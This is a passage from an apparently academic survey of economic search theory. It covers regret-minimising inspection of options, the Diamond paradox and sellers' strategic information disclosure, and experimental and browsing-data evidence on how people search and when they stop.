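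Now suppose she knows only that both options have the same chance of being good, and thinks any chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before she starts, each option still has an even chance of being good, and the first is still worth inspecting. But if the first is bad, the second's chance of being good falls to one third and its reservation value to 0.4, so she takes the fallback. She also stops if the first is good, so she never inspects the second.

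Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, shows that this kind of discouragement is common. His buyer knows which prices are possible but not how likely each is, and she revises her beliefs after each quote. As she sees more high prices, she generally becomes more willing to accept one. She will visit only a limited number of sellers, whatever prices she finds. Lower search costs make her more selective, as they do when she knows the odds.

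However, she may no longer have a simple cut-off price. Suppose she thinks that either every seller asks $3 or half ask $2 and half ask $1, with both cases equally likely. Each quotation costs her 30 cents. If the first seller asks $3, she should accept, because everyone else asks the same. If he asks $2, she should try another, because she has an even chance of saving $1. So she accepts $3 but refuses $2. Rothschild proves that this cannot happen if her beliefs have a standard form called a Dirichlet distribution, which includes the case where she initially thinks all possible sets of odds are equally likely. He thought the result probably held more widely but would be hard to extend.

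Someone who faces the same choice repeatedly can learn the odds from experience. *Bandit Algorithms for Prophet Inequality and Pandora's Box* (2022) starts with a searcher who opens two boxes in a fixed order without knowing what either tends to contain. In each round she sets a threshold for stopping after the first box, and she uses the results to narrow the range of thresholds. For the general problem with independent boxes, Beyhaghi and Cai report that her total loss from not knowing the odds can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

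### Choosing to minimise regret

A searcher with no past results may be unwilling to assign odds to the options' values. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, assume that she treats every combination of values as possible and allows the values to be linked in any way. In their main model, each option contains either a prize or nothing, the prize is the same size in both, the fallback is worth 0, and she must inspect an option before taking it.

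Auster and Che have the decision-maker minimise her greatest possible regret. Her regret is the difference between her payoff and that of someone who knew from the start what every option contained. That person would open the one with the lowest inspection cost among the options with a prize, or nothing if all were empty. Maximising her worst possible payoff would not be a useful rule, because in the worst case every option is empty and she should never look.

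Suppose there is one option, which either holds a prize of 100 or is empty, and the fee to open it is 40. If the searcher always opens it, her regret is 40 when it is empty. If she never opens it, her regret is 60 when it holds the prize. If she opens it with probability 0.6, her expected regret is 24 in both cases.

With two such options, she can also regret starting with the wrong one. Auster and Che prove that her regret is greatest when there is at most one prize. If there were two, removing the one that costs more to reach would not affect the informed person and could only leave the searcher worse off. Her best plan is to start searching with probability one half, toss a coin to decide which option to open first, and always open the second if the first is empty. If there is no prize, she wastes 80 half the time, so her expected regret is 40. If there is one prize, she misses a gain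 of 60 half the time because she doesn't search, and wastes 40 a quarter of the time because she opens the empty option first, so her expected regret is again 40.

She randomises the order because, with a fixed order, the prize could always be in the second option, and she could then do no better than an expected regret of 48. She randomises whether to start because always starting and never starting each do badly in some case. Once she has started, an empty first option makes her more willing to continue. Her plan is a best response to the belief that the prize is equally likely to be in the first option, in the second or nowhere. If the first is empty, the chance that the second has the prize rises from one third to one half, so opening it is worth 50 and costs 40. The second option looks better after a bad first result because at most one option has the prize, whereas in the street example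 a bad first result made the second look worse.

When the fees differ, it is natural for the decision-maker to inspect the cheaper option first. The table applies Auster and Che's formulas to a prize of 100.

| Fees | Chance that she starts | Which option she opens first | Chance that she goes on if it is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 50% | Either, with equal probability | 100% |
| 20 and 30 | 66% | The cheaper one 70% of the time | 100% |
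| 20 and 50 | 55% | Always the cheaper one | 91% |

With fees this low relative to the prize, the decision-maker randomizes which option she inspects first only if the prize is at least c₂²/c₁, where c₁ is the lower fee and c₂ the higher. If the fees are further apart, she always starts with the option that has the lower fee and may stop without inspecting the second.

Adding an option can therefore make her less likely to search. At a fee of 40, she starts searching 60 per cent of the time when there is one option, half the time when there are two identical ones, and never when there are five or more. At a fee of 70, she would start 30 per cent of the time with one option and never with two. Even if she were sure that one of the two had the prize, she would pay 105 on average to find it. Auster and Che offer this as an explanation of choice overload, the finding that people sometimes choose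 nothing when they have more to choose from.

### Other values and a little more knowledge

If an option can be worth anything from 0 to 100, the same plan works for two options as long as the fee is at least a quarter of the maximum. At a fee of 40, she opens the second option whenever the first is worth less than 60. At lower fees, any fixed cut-off could lead her to pay for a worthless second option when the first is just below the cut-off, or to miss a second option worth 100 when the first is just above it. So she randomises the cut-off as well. At a fee of 10, she opens the second option 96 per cent of the time if the first is worth nothing, 91 per cent if it is worth 50 and 65 per cent if it is worth 80. She always stops if the first is worth more than about 86.

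Auster and Che also consider a searcher who knows that the options are independent and equally likely to have the prize, but doesn't know what that probability is. With two options and a fee of 40, she inspects the first 53 per cent of the time and, if it is empty, inspects the second 60 per cent of the time. Finding one option empty no longer makes the other more likely to have the prize, so she has less reason to continue.

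In the earlier *Robust sequential search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021) consider a searcher who draws alternatives independently from one unknown distribution. They compare her payoff with the best payoff available to someone who knows the distribution but not what each draw will be, a much less demanding standard than Auster and Che's. They also require her rule to do well after every possible history, which rules with a fixed cut-off fail to do. The rules they derive always achieve more than a quarter of the best payoff, more than half if each alternative has only two possible values, and more than two thirds if the fallback exceeds a sixth of the highest possible value. But because all the alternatives look the same beforehand, the searcher never has to decide where to start, and that decision is the main source of regret in Auster and Che's model.

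### Is regret a good standard?

The case for minimising regret is strongest when the searcher faces an unfamiliar choice once and has no basis for assigning odds. With this approach, she can weigh a missed prize against a wasted inspection fee and reach a definite plan, even if the options are linked in ways she cannot describe.

One objection is that she may not want to carry out the plan. In the example with two options and fees of 40, she plans to open the second whenever the first is empty. But once she has found the first empty, only one option remains, and to minimise regret from that point she should open it only 60 per cent of the time. If she foresees this, she should start searching 65 per cent of the time instead of half, and her greatest expected regret rises from 40 to about 42. The searcher who knows that the options are independent and have the same odds does not have this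 difficulty, because her plan remains best at every step.

Minimising regret also makes a decision-maker's choice depend on options she could ignore. A second option can never make someone who maximises her expected payoff worse off, but it may lead a regret-minimiser to stop searching. It makes the regret-minimiser do worse only in comparison with someone who knows where the prize is, a standard nobody in her position could meet.

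Finally, if the searcher has some idea of the odds, she can do worse by minimising regret than by using them. Suppose each of the two options independently has an even chance of containing the prize. A searcher who knew this would always start and would expect to gain 15, while the regret-minimiser starts only half the time and expects to gain 7.5. If each chance were 30 per cent, the informed searcher would never start, while the regret-minimiser would lose 8.5 on average. She may therefore do better using even rough odds, if she trusts them, than following a plan that allows for every possibility.

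## Sellers who control what an inspection shows

A landlord who has just shown the renter the near flat wants her to sign before she views the far one. He can influence her through the rent, what he lets her see and how long he holds the flat. The other landlord can do the same, so whether she views a second flat depends on both landlords' choices as well as her own fees and odds. In the simplest model of such a market, no buyer visits a second seller.

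### Identical products and hidden prices

Peter Diamond published that model in 1971. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each shop $20 and is worth $50 to every shopper. Shoppers learn a shop's price only when they arrive. Their first visit is free, and going on to the other shop costs $10.

If shoppers expect both shops to charge $30, a shopper who finds a price of $39 will still pay it, because going to the other shop would save her $9 and cost her $10. *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* explains that, in general, a buyer who expects a price of p₀ accepts any price below p₀ + c, where c is the cost of going to the other shop. Each shop therefore gains by charging almost $40, so shoppers are wrong to expect $30. If they expect $40, each shop gains by charging almost $50. Raising the price stops being profitable only at $50, the price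 a shop with no rival would charge. Cutting the price doesn't help either, because shoppers can't see the cut until they arrive, and those who arrive would buy anyway.

Every shopper buys the kettle at the first shop for $50. The second shop sells the same kettle at the same price, so its reservation value is $10 below the value of the offer she already has, and she should stop.

If the travel cost were 10 cents, the price would rise in smaller steps but still end at $50, even with a hundred shops. If the second trip were free, the shops would undercut each other until the price reached $20. Economists call this result the Diamond paradox, since even a tiny search cost raises the price from $20 to $50.

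### Two ways to bring back competition

In 1986 Asher Wolinsky changed the model by letting each buyer value each seller's product differently. She learns her value for a product, along with its price, when she visits the seller. Suppose there are many sellers, values are uniform between 0 and 1, production is free and each visit after the first costs 1/32. Before subtracting prices, a product's reservation value is 1 − √(2/32) = 3/4. If all sellers charge the same price, a buyer stops at the first product worth at least 3/4 to her, so she leaves the first seller three times out of four.

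A seller who raises its price now loses the visitors who were only just willing to stop. If its rivals charge p̃ and it charges p, it sells to a share 1/4 + p̃ − p of its visitors, so its revenue per visitor is p(1/4 + p̃ − p). When every seller maximizes this revenue and all charge the same price, that price is 1/4. A seller with no rivals would charge 1/2.

In Dale Stahl's 1989 model, the products are still identical, but some buyers can visit every seller for free. Suppose half of the kettle shoppers can do this. If both shops charged the same price above $20, either could win all the free searchers by charging slightly less, while at $20 either could charge more and still sell to the paying searchers who came to it first. So the shops choose their prices at random, between $27.40 and $42.19, with an average of $32.19. A paying searcher who finds the highest price is indifferent between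 buying at that price and spending $10 to try the other shop.

Buyers who search for free lower the price for everyone, but in Stahl's model they are the only ones who see a second shop. Buyers with a search cost always stop at the first, however many sellers there are. Adding sellers pushes prices back up towards the monopoly price, as *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* points out, because each seller becomes less likely to win the free searchers and concentrates on the other buyers.

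### Sellers who choose what a visit reveals

Wolinsky's buyers learn exactly what a product is worth to them. In practice, the seller often decides how much a visitor learns, for example by limiting a test drive. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox*, adds this choice to Wolinsky's model. A buyer discovers a seller's price and how much the seller reveals only after she arrives. Whitmeyer proves that in any symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all sellers behave alike, buyers visit at most one seller.

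His example starts from the prices above. At a price of 1/4, a seller who reveals everything sells to a quarter of its visitors and earns 1/16 per visitor. Suppose it instead reveals the exact value when the value is below 1/2, and otherwise reveals only that the value is above 1/2. Values in the upper half average 3/4, which is just enough to make a visitor stop. The seller now sells to half of its visitors and earns 1/8 per visitor, twice as much.

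Sellers have the same incentive whenever buyers search. A buyer will pay for a visit only if some results would be strictly better than her stopping point, since otherwise she could not recover the fee. She leaves only if the result is worse. A seller whose inspection can produce both kinds of result can make a few of the poor ones indistinguishable from the good ones. As long as the average of these results stays above her stopping point, she buys in either case. This garbling remains profitable until every result is good enough to make her stop.

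Once no buyer leaves, Diamond's argument applies to the price. Each seller can charge a little more than buyers expect, so the price rises until it equals the product's average value of 1/2. The buyer's expected payoff falls from about 0.53 under full information to zero.

An adviser who earns a fee for each report has the opposite incentive. In *Persuaded Search* (Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson, 2024), the adviser groups mediocre products with bad ones so that the buyer rejects them and pays for another report.

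### Advertised prices

If buyers can see prices before they visit, a seller can attract them by charging less. Whitmeyer shows that this lowers prices but does not bring back search. Sellers still have a reason to pool results once a visitor arrives, so buyers expect to learn nothing useful. All the products then look the same, so buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production. In the example, the buyer visits one seller and gets a product worth 1/2 on average for free.

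Buyers sometimes visit a second seller if sellers can also advertise how much a visit will reveal, as in Pak Hung Au and Whitmeyer's *Attraction Via Prices and Information*. Suppose again that two products are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and that every visit costs 0.1, including the first. If sellers advertise only prices, the buyer pays nothing for the product and gets 0.4 on average after the cost of the visit. If they also advertise information, both promise to reveal everything and set random prices between 0.4 and 0.8. The buyer visits the cheaper seller first and visits the other only if the first product turns out to be worthless to her, which happens half the time.

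However, full information again weakens price competition, and with two sellers the buyer gets only 0.2 on average. With three sellers she gets 0.4 either way. With four she gets 0.55 when sellers advertise information, because she is more likely to find a good product and prices are lower.

### Attracting a visitor and persuading her to stop

Au and Whitmeyer's *Attraction versus Persuasion* holds prices fixed and looks only at advertised information. A seller who promises to reveal more has a higher reservation value, so buyers visit it earlier, but it is less likely to keep them.

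Suppose two sellers each have a product that is worth 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. If both reveal everything, each makes half of the sales. A seller who switches to revealing nothing has the lower reservation value, so the buyer visits that seller second, and only if the other product is worthless. This happens with probability 1 − μ, and the buyer then always takes the second seller's product. Switching therefore increases a seller's sales if 1 − μ is more than 1/2, so both sellers reveal everything if μ is at least 1/2. Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Information Provision in a Sequential Search Setting*, give the condition for n sellers as μ ≥ 1 − (1/n)^(1/(n−1)), so the threshold for three sellers is about 0.42.

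If μ is lower, no single level of information can be an equilibrium. When both sellers reveal the same partial amount, either can reveal slightly more and receive every first visit. Sellers therefore choose at random how much to reveal, and similar firms end up with different policies. *Attraction versus Persuasion* gives the example of antivirus companies whose free trials last 7, 14 or 30 days.

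A small search cost can therefore help the buyer. Suppose μ is 1/2. If she could see both sellers' results for free, neither seller would gain from being visited first. In equilibrium, her estimate of each product's value would be uniform between 0 and 1, and the better of two such estimates averages 0.67. If each visit instead costs her a small amount c, both sellers reveal everything. She then makes 1.5 visits on average and gets 0.75 − 1.5c, which is more than 0.67 if c is below about 0.056.

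The trade-off disappears if a visit always reveals everything and the seller controls only the advertisement, as in Du and colleagues. The seller can then influence only whether the buyer visits.

### Sellers who all know about the same product

In the models so far, the buyer could not learn about one seller's product from another seller. In *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* (Board and Lu, 2015), every seller offers the same products, and the buyer is unsure which of them suits her. She can therefore visit a second seller to learn more about the same products.

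One example is a book on game theory. Net of its price, it is worth 1 to the buyer if it suits her and −1 if it does not. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it suits her. A seller with no rivals would let her discover some of the cases where it does not, just enough to raise that chance to 50 per cent in the remaining cases. She then buys 60 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average.

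Whether competition improves on this depends on whether sellers can observe what she already believes, for example by tracking her online. Suppose they can, another visit costs 0.05, and all other sellers either rule the book out or raise her estimate to 80 per cent. If one seller instead raised it only to 76 per cent, she would still have no reason to make another visit, and that seller's chance of a sale would rise from 37.5 to 39.5 per cent. Other sellers can then go lower in the same way, until the estimate is back at 50 per cent.

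If sellers can't observe a buyer's beliefs, she can visit a second seller after the first and receive the same information as a newcomer. Because the second seller's evidence is independent, it can expose a mistake left by the first seller's evidence. To keep her from leaving, the first seller must raise her estimate to about 95 per cent if a visit costs 0.05, or 99 per cent if it costs 0.01. At a cost of 0.05, she gains 0.28 on average before subtracting the fee for her first visit, compared with 0.3 if she knew the truth.

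She deals with only one seller in both cases, so the number of visits doesn't show how much competition is helping her. Anonymity also helps other buyers, since sellers must reveal more to everyone. Board and Lu find that if anonymity costs even a little, all buyers choosing it is not an equilibrium, because each would prefer to rely on the others' anonymity.

These results have exceptions. If sellers can't observe the buyer's beliefs and she already thinks the book is at least 50 per cent likely to suit her, revealing nothing is also an equilibrium. If they can observe her beliefs but sell both a cheap and an expensive version, there can be a second equilibrium in which they reveal more than a monopolist would. The published version of *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* adds that sellers who can coordinate what they reveal can also sustain the monopoly level of information.

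### Being first and discouraging a return

A seller can also benefit from being visited first, even if a visit reveals everything. Suppose two sellers both charge 1/4, buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and a second visit costs 1/32. The seller whom every buyer visits first sells to 50 per cent of them, and the other sells to 44 per cent. Mark Armstrong, John Vickers and Jidong Zhou (2009), in *Prominence and Consumer Search*, call the first seller prominent and find that it charges less than its rivals. Buyers who reach a later seller have already been disappointed by an earlier one, so they are less likely to leave over a slightly higher price.

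A prominent seller may also try to prevent recall, the buyer's option to come back, by making an exploding offer, which she must accept immediately or lose. In the uniform example, this lowers the value at which the buyer stops from 3/4 to 1/2, and the chance of a second visit falls from 75 to 50 per cent. But the seller sells no more than before, because it gains a quarter of buyers who would have left and loses a quarter who would have left and come back.

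With other values, an exploding offer can help or hurt the near landlord. Suppose the renter must view a flat before taking it and finds the near one noisy. If viewing the far flat costs $40, she will go whether or not he holds his flat for her, so an exploding offer only loses him the rentals he would have made when she came back. If the viewing costs $230, she will go if he holds the flat, because that gives her $420 on average. If he refuses, she will take the noisy flat, which is worth $400 to her, because she would expect only $370 from going.

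A buy-now discount is a milder version. Suppose the first seller in the uniform example charges 0.25 to a buyer who accepts at once and 0.30 to one who comes back, while its rival still charges 0.25. The chance that the buyer visits the rival falls from 75 to about 65 per cent. The first seller still sells to half of all buyers, but about 15 per cent of all buyers now return and pay the higher price, so its profit rises from 0.125 to 0.132.

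In *Search Deterrence* (2016), Armstrong and Zhou consider sellers who cannot commit to a price for returning buyers. A buyer who returns has probably found nothing better, which gives the seller a reason to charge her more. Buyers foresee this, so an ordinary offer can have the same effect as an exploding one.

### Unequal sellers, paid first visits and broken promises

Whitmeyer's theorem covers only equilibria in which all sellers behave alike. With two sellers, fixed prices and hidden information, the pooling argument also works when the sellers differ. Suppose the buyer starts with seller 1, so z₁ is at least z₂. She stops after any result of z₂ or more. Some results must be above z₁, and therefore above z₂, because otherwise the first visit could never be worth its fee. If others were below z₂, seller 1 could pool some of them with the high ones and lose the buyer less often. So no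 result is below z₂, and she never visits seller 2.

If both landlords could hide the noise, the renter would take the near flat after one viewing and get $670 on average instead of $775.

The free first visit matters more when prices are hidden. In Whitmeyer's model, the price equals the product's average value, so a buyer who had to pay for her first visit would expect to lose the fee. She would therefore stay at home, and there would be no market. When sellers advertise prices, a fee for the first visit only reduces her payoff by that amount.

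These models also assume that a seller commits to a way of showing its product before it knows how much the buyer will value the product. *Attraction Via Prices and Information* instead considers sellers who know this value and can say anything. Every seller then makes whichever claim is most likely to produce a sale, so the buyer learns nothing useful and again visits only one seller.

Sellers who want to attract visitors by promising information must be able to commit to that promise, because a promise they can break attracts nobody. Whitmeyer mentions a car buyer whose advertised test drive turned out to be a trip round the dealer's car park. If binding promises are possible but optional, every seller makes one, because buyers assume that a seller who promises nothing will reveal nothing useful.

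### Buyers with unequal search costs

A recent paper, Dongjin Hwang and Ilwoo Hwang's *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search*, shows that the paradox survives when buyers' search costs differ, as long as every buyer's cost is above some positive minimum. In the model, prices are fixed and buyers see a seller's information only when they visit. Whatever makes the buyer with the lowest cost stop also makes everyone else stop, so sellers reveal nothing useful.

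If some inspection costs are arbitrarily close to zero, sellers can't stop every buyer this way, and more informative equilibria are possible. Suppose there are many sellers, values are uniform between 0 and 1, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.08. In the most informative equilibrium, sellers reveal values below 0.6 exactly and group all higher ones together, so a buyer who learns only that a value is in the higher group expects 0.8. Every buyer moves on to another seller after seeing a value below 0.6, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and stops otherwise. Buyers with low costs therefore search no longer than those with the highest cost, although they would under full information.

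This equilibrium requires enough buyers with low inspection costs. If fewer than 10 per cent of buyers had costs below 0.05, a seller could give them up and concentrate on the rest, and in the only equilibrium with many sellers, inspection would reveal nothing useful. Even in the most favourable case, revealing nothing is also an equilibrium.

Raphael Boleslavsky and Silvana Krasteva's *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* follows Stahl in including both buyers who search for free and buyers who pay. Suppose two sellers each offer a product that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and at least 80 per cent of buyers pay 0.1 per visit. In equilibrium, a buyer's estimate of a product's value after a visit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Paying buyers always stop at the first seller, because their estimate is never below the other seller's reservation value of 0.4.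 Free searchers visit both sellers and choose the product with the higher estimate, which averages 0.53.

A seller could instead reveal some of the worthless products, which would raise the estimate to 0.6 in all other cases and win nearly every free searcher who saw that estimate. If fewer than 80 per cent of buyers pay, this gain outweighs the loss of some paying buyers, and the equilibrium no longer holds. Boleslavsky and Krasteva find that when values vary continuously, sellers in such a market reveal the lowest values accurately, and paying buyers who see one of these values go on to another seller.

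This happens only when there are few sellers. When there are many, a buyer who leaves is unlikely to return, and a moderately good estimate rarely wins over a buyer who searches for free. Sellers therefore hide all the low values, and buyers who pay to search stop at the first seller. These buyers get only the average value minus the fee, so more competition can leave them worse off.

Higher search costs can also make sellers reveal more. In the example with two products, raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 widens the range of estimates to between 0.3 and 0.7, because buyers who pay to search will now stop at a lower estimate. Buyers who search for free get 0.57 instead of 0.53, while those who pay get 0.3 instead of 0.4. In Stahl's model, where sellers compete on price, a higher search cost raises prices for everyone.

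The two papers make opposite predictions about what sellers hide in large markets. Hwang and Hwang's sellers reveal low values and group the high ones, while Boleslavsky and Krasteva's group the low values and reveal the highest. The difference comes from the lowest search cost among buyers who pay to search. If it is clearly above zero, sellers can make all of these buyers stop at the first visit and still compete for the buyers who search for free. If it is close to zero, some of the paying buyers will keep searching whenever another visit might teach them something.

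## How people search in experiments and in markets

The rules described so far describe how a searcher should act. To learn what people actually do, economists have run laboratory experiments, where they set the odds and fees and can work out the best plan. They have also studied the browsing records of online shoppers, whose odds and fees they have to infer.

### A safe box and a risky box

In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris gave sixty people at the University of Cyprus a two-option problem a hundred times each. A risky box had a 25% chance of containing 100 coins. A safe box had a 50% chance of containing a prize of 41 to 99 coins, the size of which subjects learned at the start of each round. Each box was otherwise empty, and opening one cost 20 coins. Half of the subjects could keep only a box they had opened. The other half had to open one box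 but could then take the other unopened.

The risky box has a reservation value of 100 − 20/0.25 = 20, and the safe box has a reservation value of its prize minus 40. Under mandatory inspection, subjects should therefore open the risky box first if the safe prize is below 60 and the safe box first if it is above 60. They should keep any prize they find and open the other box if the first is empty. Subjects who could take the second box unopened should always open the risky one first. If it is empty, they should take the safe box unopened, so they should never open a second box.

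| Share of rounds | Mandatory inspection | Second box may be taken unopened |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the risky box first | 31% | 76% |
| Opened the right box first | 74% | 76% |
| Followed the best plan throughout | 58% | 75% |
| Followed it throughout, last 50 rounds | 59% | 82% |

The change in rules shifted people's choices in the direction Doval's theory predicts. Under mandatory inspection, they opened the risky box first in about as many rounds as they should have, but often in the wrong ones. On average, they switched to the safe box when its prize reached about 67 instead of the optimal 60. Short-sightedness does not explain this error, because a subject who simply chose the box that was worth more on its own would have switched at 50. Lykopoulos and colleagues note that a mild taste for risk would explain it.

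Subjects who could take the second box unopened almost always finished correctly if they had started correctly. When inspection was mandatory, subjects who had started correctly still made a later mistake in more than a fifth of rounds, either giving up after an empty box or opening another after finding a prize. Giving up could simply be caution, since a subject who found the safe box empty had to pay 20 coins for a one-in-four chance of 100, an average gain of only 5.

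The order of inspection is also hard to learn because mistakes cost little. With a safe prize of 70, starting with the wrong box under mandatory inspection costs 1.25 coins on average. Only the subjects who could take a box unopened improved with practice, but their best plan was also the same in every round. Lykopoulos and colleagues ran further sessions with the safe prize fixed at 50 or 90, and the difference in learning disappeared.

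Subjects gained 14.7 coins a round from being allowed to take the second box unopened. People who made no mistakes would have gained about 13, so most of the subjects' gain came from the extra choice itself.

Everyone in the experiment had to open at least one box. At a fee of 20 coins, a subject free to open neither should have taken a box unopened, the safe one if its prize was above 50 and the risky one otherwise. With a prize of 70, for example, taking the safe box unopened is worth 35 on average, compared with 31.25 for opening the risky one first. The results therefore show how people behave after a compulsory first look, but not whether they would have recognised that opening either box wasn't worth the fee.

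### Looking too much and too little

Descamps, Massoni and Page, in *Learning to hesitate*, studied repeated looks at a single source, as in Wald's problem. They asked 162 students in Australia to guess which of two urns a computer had chosen. One urn held six white balls and four black, and the other held the reverse. A correct guess paid $20. Before guessing, students could pay to see balls drawn from the chosen urn, with each ball returned before the next draw. Each student faced a fixed fee of 10 cents, 50 cents or $1 a ball for 80 rounds.

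| Fee per ball | Best time to stop | Average draws under this rule | Average draws by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | One colour leads by five | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| $0.50 | One colour leads by two | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| $1.00 | After the first ball | 1 | 4.2 |

The students bought about four balls at $1 each, though only the first was worth buying. It raised the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 60 per cent, which was worth $2. A second ball was worth nothing on its own, because it would either match the first and confirm the guess or differ and make the urns equally likely again. Further balls improved the guess too slowly to repay their fees.

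The students responded to the fee, but far too little. When it rose tenfold, they cut their draws by a little over half, but they should have cut them by 95 per cent. They stopped at exactly the right ball in 6.8 per cent of rounds and within one ball of it in 23.5 per cent. These errors cost them between 10 and 25 per cent of what they could have earned. Students whom a separate test classed as risk neutral did no better than the rest. With practice, the students facing the two higher fees moved closer to the best rule, while those paying 10 cents kept stopping too early.

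Students may have bought too many balls at $1 partly because a new ball appeared every two seconds until they stopped the process, so anyone who hesitated paid for another. That cannot explain why students stopped too soon when balls were cheap.

In older experiments on job and price search, people tended to stop too soon. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) reviews several of them. Schotter and Braunstein found in 1981 that their subjects broadly followed a cut-off rule but searched less than they should have. In a 1990 experiment by Kogut, people went back to an offer they had passed over about a third of the time. Someone with a fixed cut-off would have taken that offer when it first appeared.

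### Satisficing

Herbert Simon suggested in 1955 that people examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, rather than looking for the best. He called this satisficing. A satisficer searches until she finds an option at or above a fixed level.

Satisficing, or stopping at the first option that reaches a fixed level, can be optimal. If all the options have the same known odds and the same fee, and the searcher can go back to earlier ones, then under Pandora's rule she also stops at a fixed level, however many options remain. That level is the reservation value the options share, so a satisficer who happens to use it searches optimally.

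A reservation value depends on the next option's odds and fee, but a satisficer's level need not. Suppose the renter must view a flat before taking it and considers anything worth $800 or more good enough. At the original fees, this rule leads her to the best choice. She keeps the near flat if it is quiet and worth $1,000, and views the far one if the near flat is noisy and worth $400. If the fee for the far flat rises to $260, its reservation value falls to $380 and she should keep even a noisy near flat. A satisficer who does not adjust her level would still view the far one. Satisficing also fails when inspection is optional and the first result is very poor, because she should then take the second option without inspecting it.

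Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's idea with students at New York University. Each student chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, written out in words as additions and subtractions, such as three plus eight minus four. Working out each sum took effort, so students missed the largest 38 per cent of the time in an ordinary version of the task and 65 per cent in the hardest version, which had 40 long sums.

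Researchers cannot tell from a person's final choice when she stopped looking. In their main experiment, Caplin and colleagues therefore paid each student for the option she had selected at a random moment, which she learned only afterwards. This gave her a reason to always keep her best find selected, so her changes of selection showed what she had found so far. Of 76 students, 68 moved from smaller to larger sums consistently enough for the researchers to treat them as searching one option at a time.

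The researchers then estimated a single stopping level for each version of the task. This level correctly described about 86 per cent of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and about 78 per cent when they were long, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted badly, because students who found a large sum early stopped early.

However, the students did not use the levels an ideal searcher would. With short sums, their level rose from about $9.50 for 10 options to $11.20 for 20 and $15.50 for 40, though the best level does not depend on the number of options. The random payment date also made a later find less likely to count, so the students should have become less demanding over time, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that they did. The students seem to have used a rule of thumb that they adjusted to the task without calculating.

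In a 2017 lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean lists two predictions that researchers can check in shopping records. A satisficer takes the last option she inspected, unless she has inspected them all, and she is more likely to stop when the best value so far is high. With only two options, the first prediction doesn't restrict which inspected option she takes, because once she inspects the second she has inspected them all and can return to the first.

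### Giving up after bad results

A searcher who is still learning how good the options tend to be may stop searching after a poor result. An experiment at Columbia University tested whether this explains choice overload, measured by how often people keep a default option when they have more alternatives.

De Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, recruited 621 people online. Each could keep a default worth 6 points or uncover other options one by one in a fixed order. The values were again written as sums, so inspecting an option took the effort of working out its value. In the main version, 307 people knew that all the options in a round came from either a good distribution or a bad one, with equal probability. A run of low values was therefore a reason to expect more low values.

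When at least one alternative was better than the default, people still kept the default 9 per cent of the time if they had one alternative, 38 per cent if they had 10, and 44 per cent if they had 20.

De Lara and Dean observed where each person stopped searching. On average, larger sets raised the share who kept the default by 32 percentage points. Of this increase, 16 points came from people who began to look but gave up before reaching anything better, 12 from people who uncovered a better option but still kept the default, perhaps because they got the sum wrong, and 4 from people who uncovered nothing. In Auster and Che's explanation of choice overload, people who fear regret become less likely to start searching, but most of the overload here arose after people had started.

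People were more likely to stop if they had already found something better than the default, if they had uncovered many options, and if the values so far pointed to the bad distribution. Any cut-off rule predicts the first effect, while the second suggests fatigue and the third suggests learning. The other 314 people knew that every value came from one fixed distribution, so they had nothing to learn from earlier values. They showed less overload, and the apparent quality of the values so far had little or no effect on when they stopped.

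### Shoppers who visit one seller

Outside the laboratory, people often inspect only one seller. De los Santos and colleagues studied more than 15,000 purchases from 15 online bookshops, using records of home internet use in the United States from 2002 and 2004. In 76 per cent of purchases, the buyer had visited only one bookshop in the week before buying. In 90 per cent, the buyer had visited only one on the day of the purchase. People shopping online for contact lenses in 2007 and 2008 visited only one retailer in 83 per cent of searches, although the average buyer paid 16 per cent more than the lowest price at a major retailer.

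These shares depend on how much of each buyer's search is recorded. Extending the period from a day to a week reduced the bookshop figure by 14 percentage points, and the data still missed anything a buyer looked at on a work computer. *Returns to Consumer Search*, a study of eBay with a fuller record of each user's activity, finds that people search extensively and that their search costs are therefore modest.

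If book buyers stopped because they had found a good price, those who visited one shop should have seen better first prices than those who went on to a second. De los Santos and colleagues checked this for Amazon and Barnes & Noble, the two largest shops. The first shop had the lower or an equal price 64 per cent of the time among buyers who visited only one of them, and 62 per cent of the time among those who visited both. Nor did they find the expected pattern when they compared only books whose prices differed by more than a quarter.

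Of the shoppers who visited two or more shops on the day they bought, 38 per cent returned to an earlier one. Of those who returned, 42 per cent had not yet tried every shop they had used before. A buyer with one fixed cut-off price would not go back while some of those shops remained untried. De los Santos and colleagues conclude that Stigler's model, in which the buyer decides beforehand how many sellers to visit, describes these shoppers better than a model in which the buyer decides after each price whether to continue.

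The returns are weaker evidence than the prices. When shops differ, a buyer following Pandora's rule may also return to an earlier shop before trying them all, because the next shop may have a lower reservation value than the last. For the price test, the researchers filled in missing prices from other people's purchases, on average about eleven days apart, and errors in these estimates could hide a small effect. Still, a good first price does not seem to be the main reason most of these buyers stopped.

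### Why one visit has many explanations

A shopper may stop after one seller because visiting another would take a lot of time, effort or money. She may have found an unusually good offer at the first seller, or expected it to be much better than the second. She may also know that the second seller's page would tell her little. Researchers who know only how many sellers she visited cannot tell which of these reasons applied.

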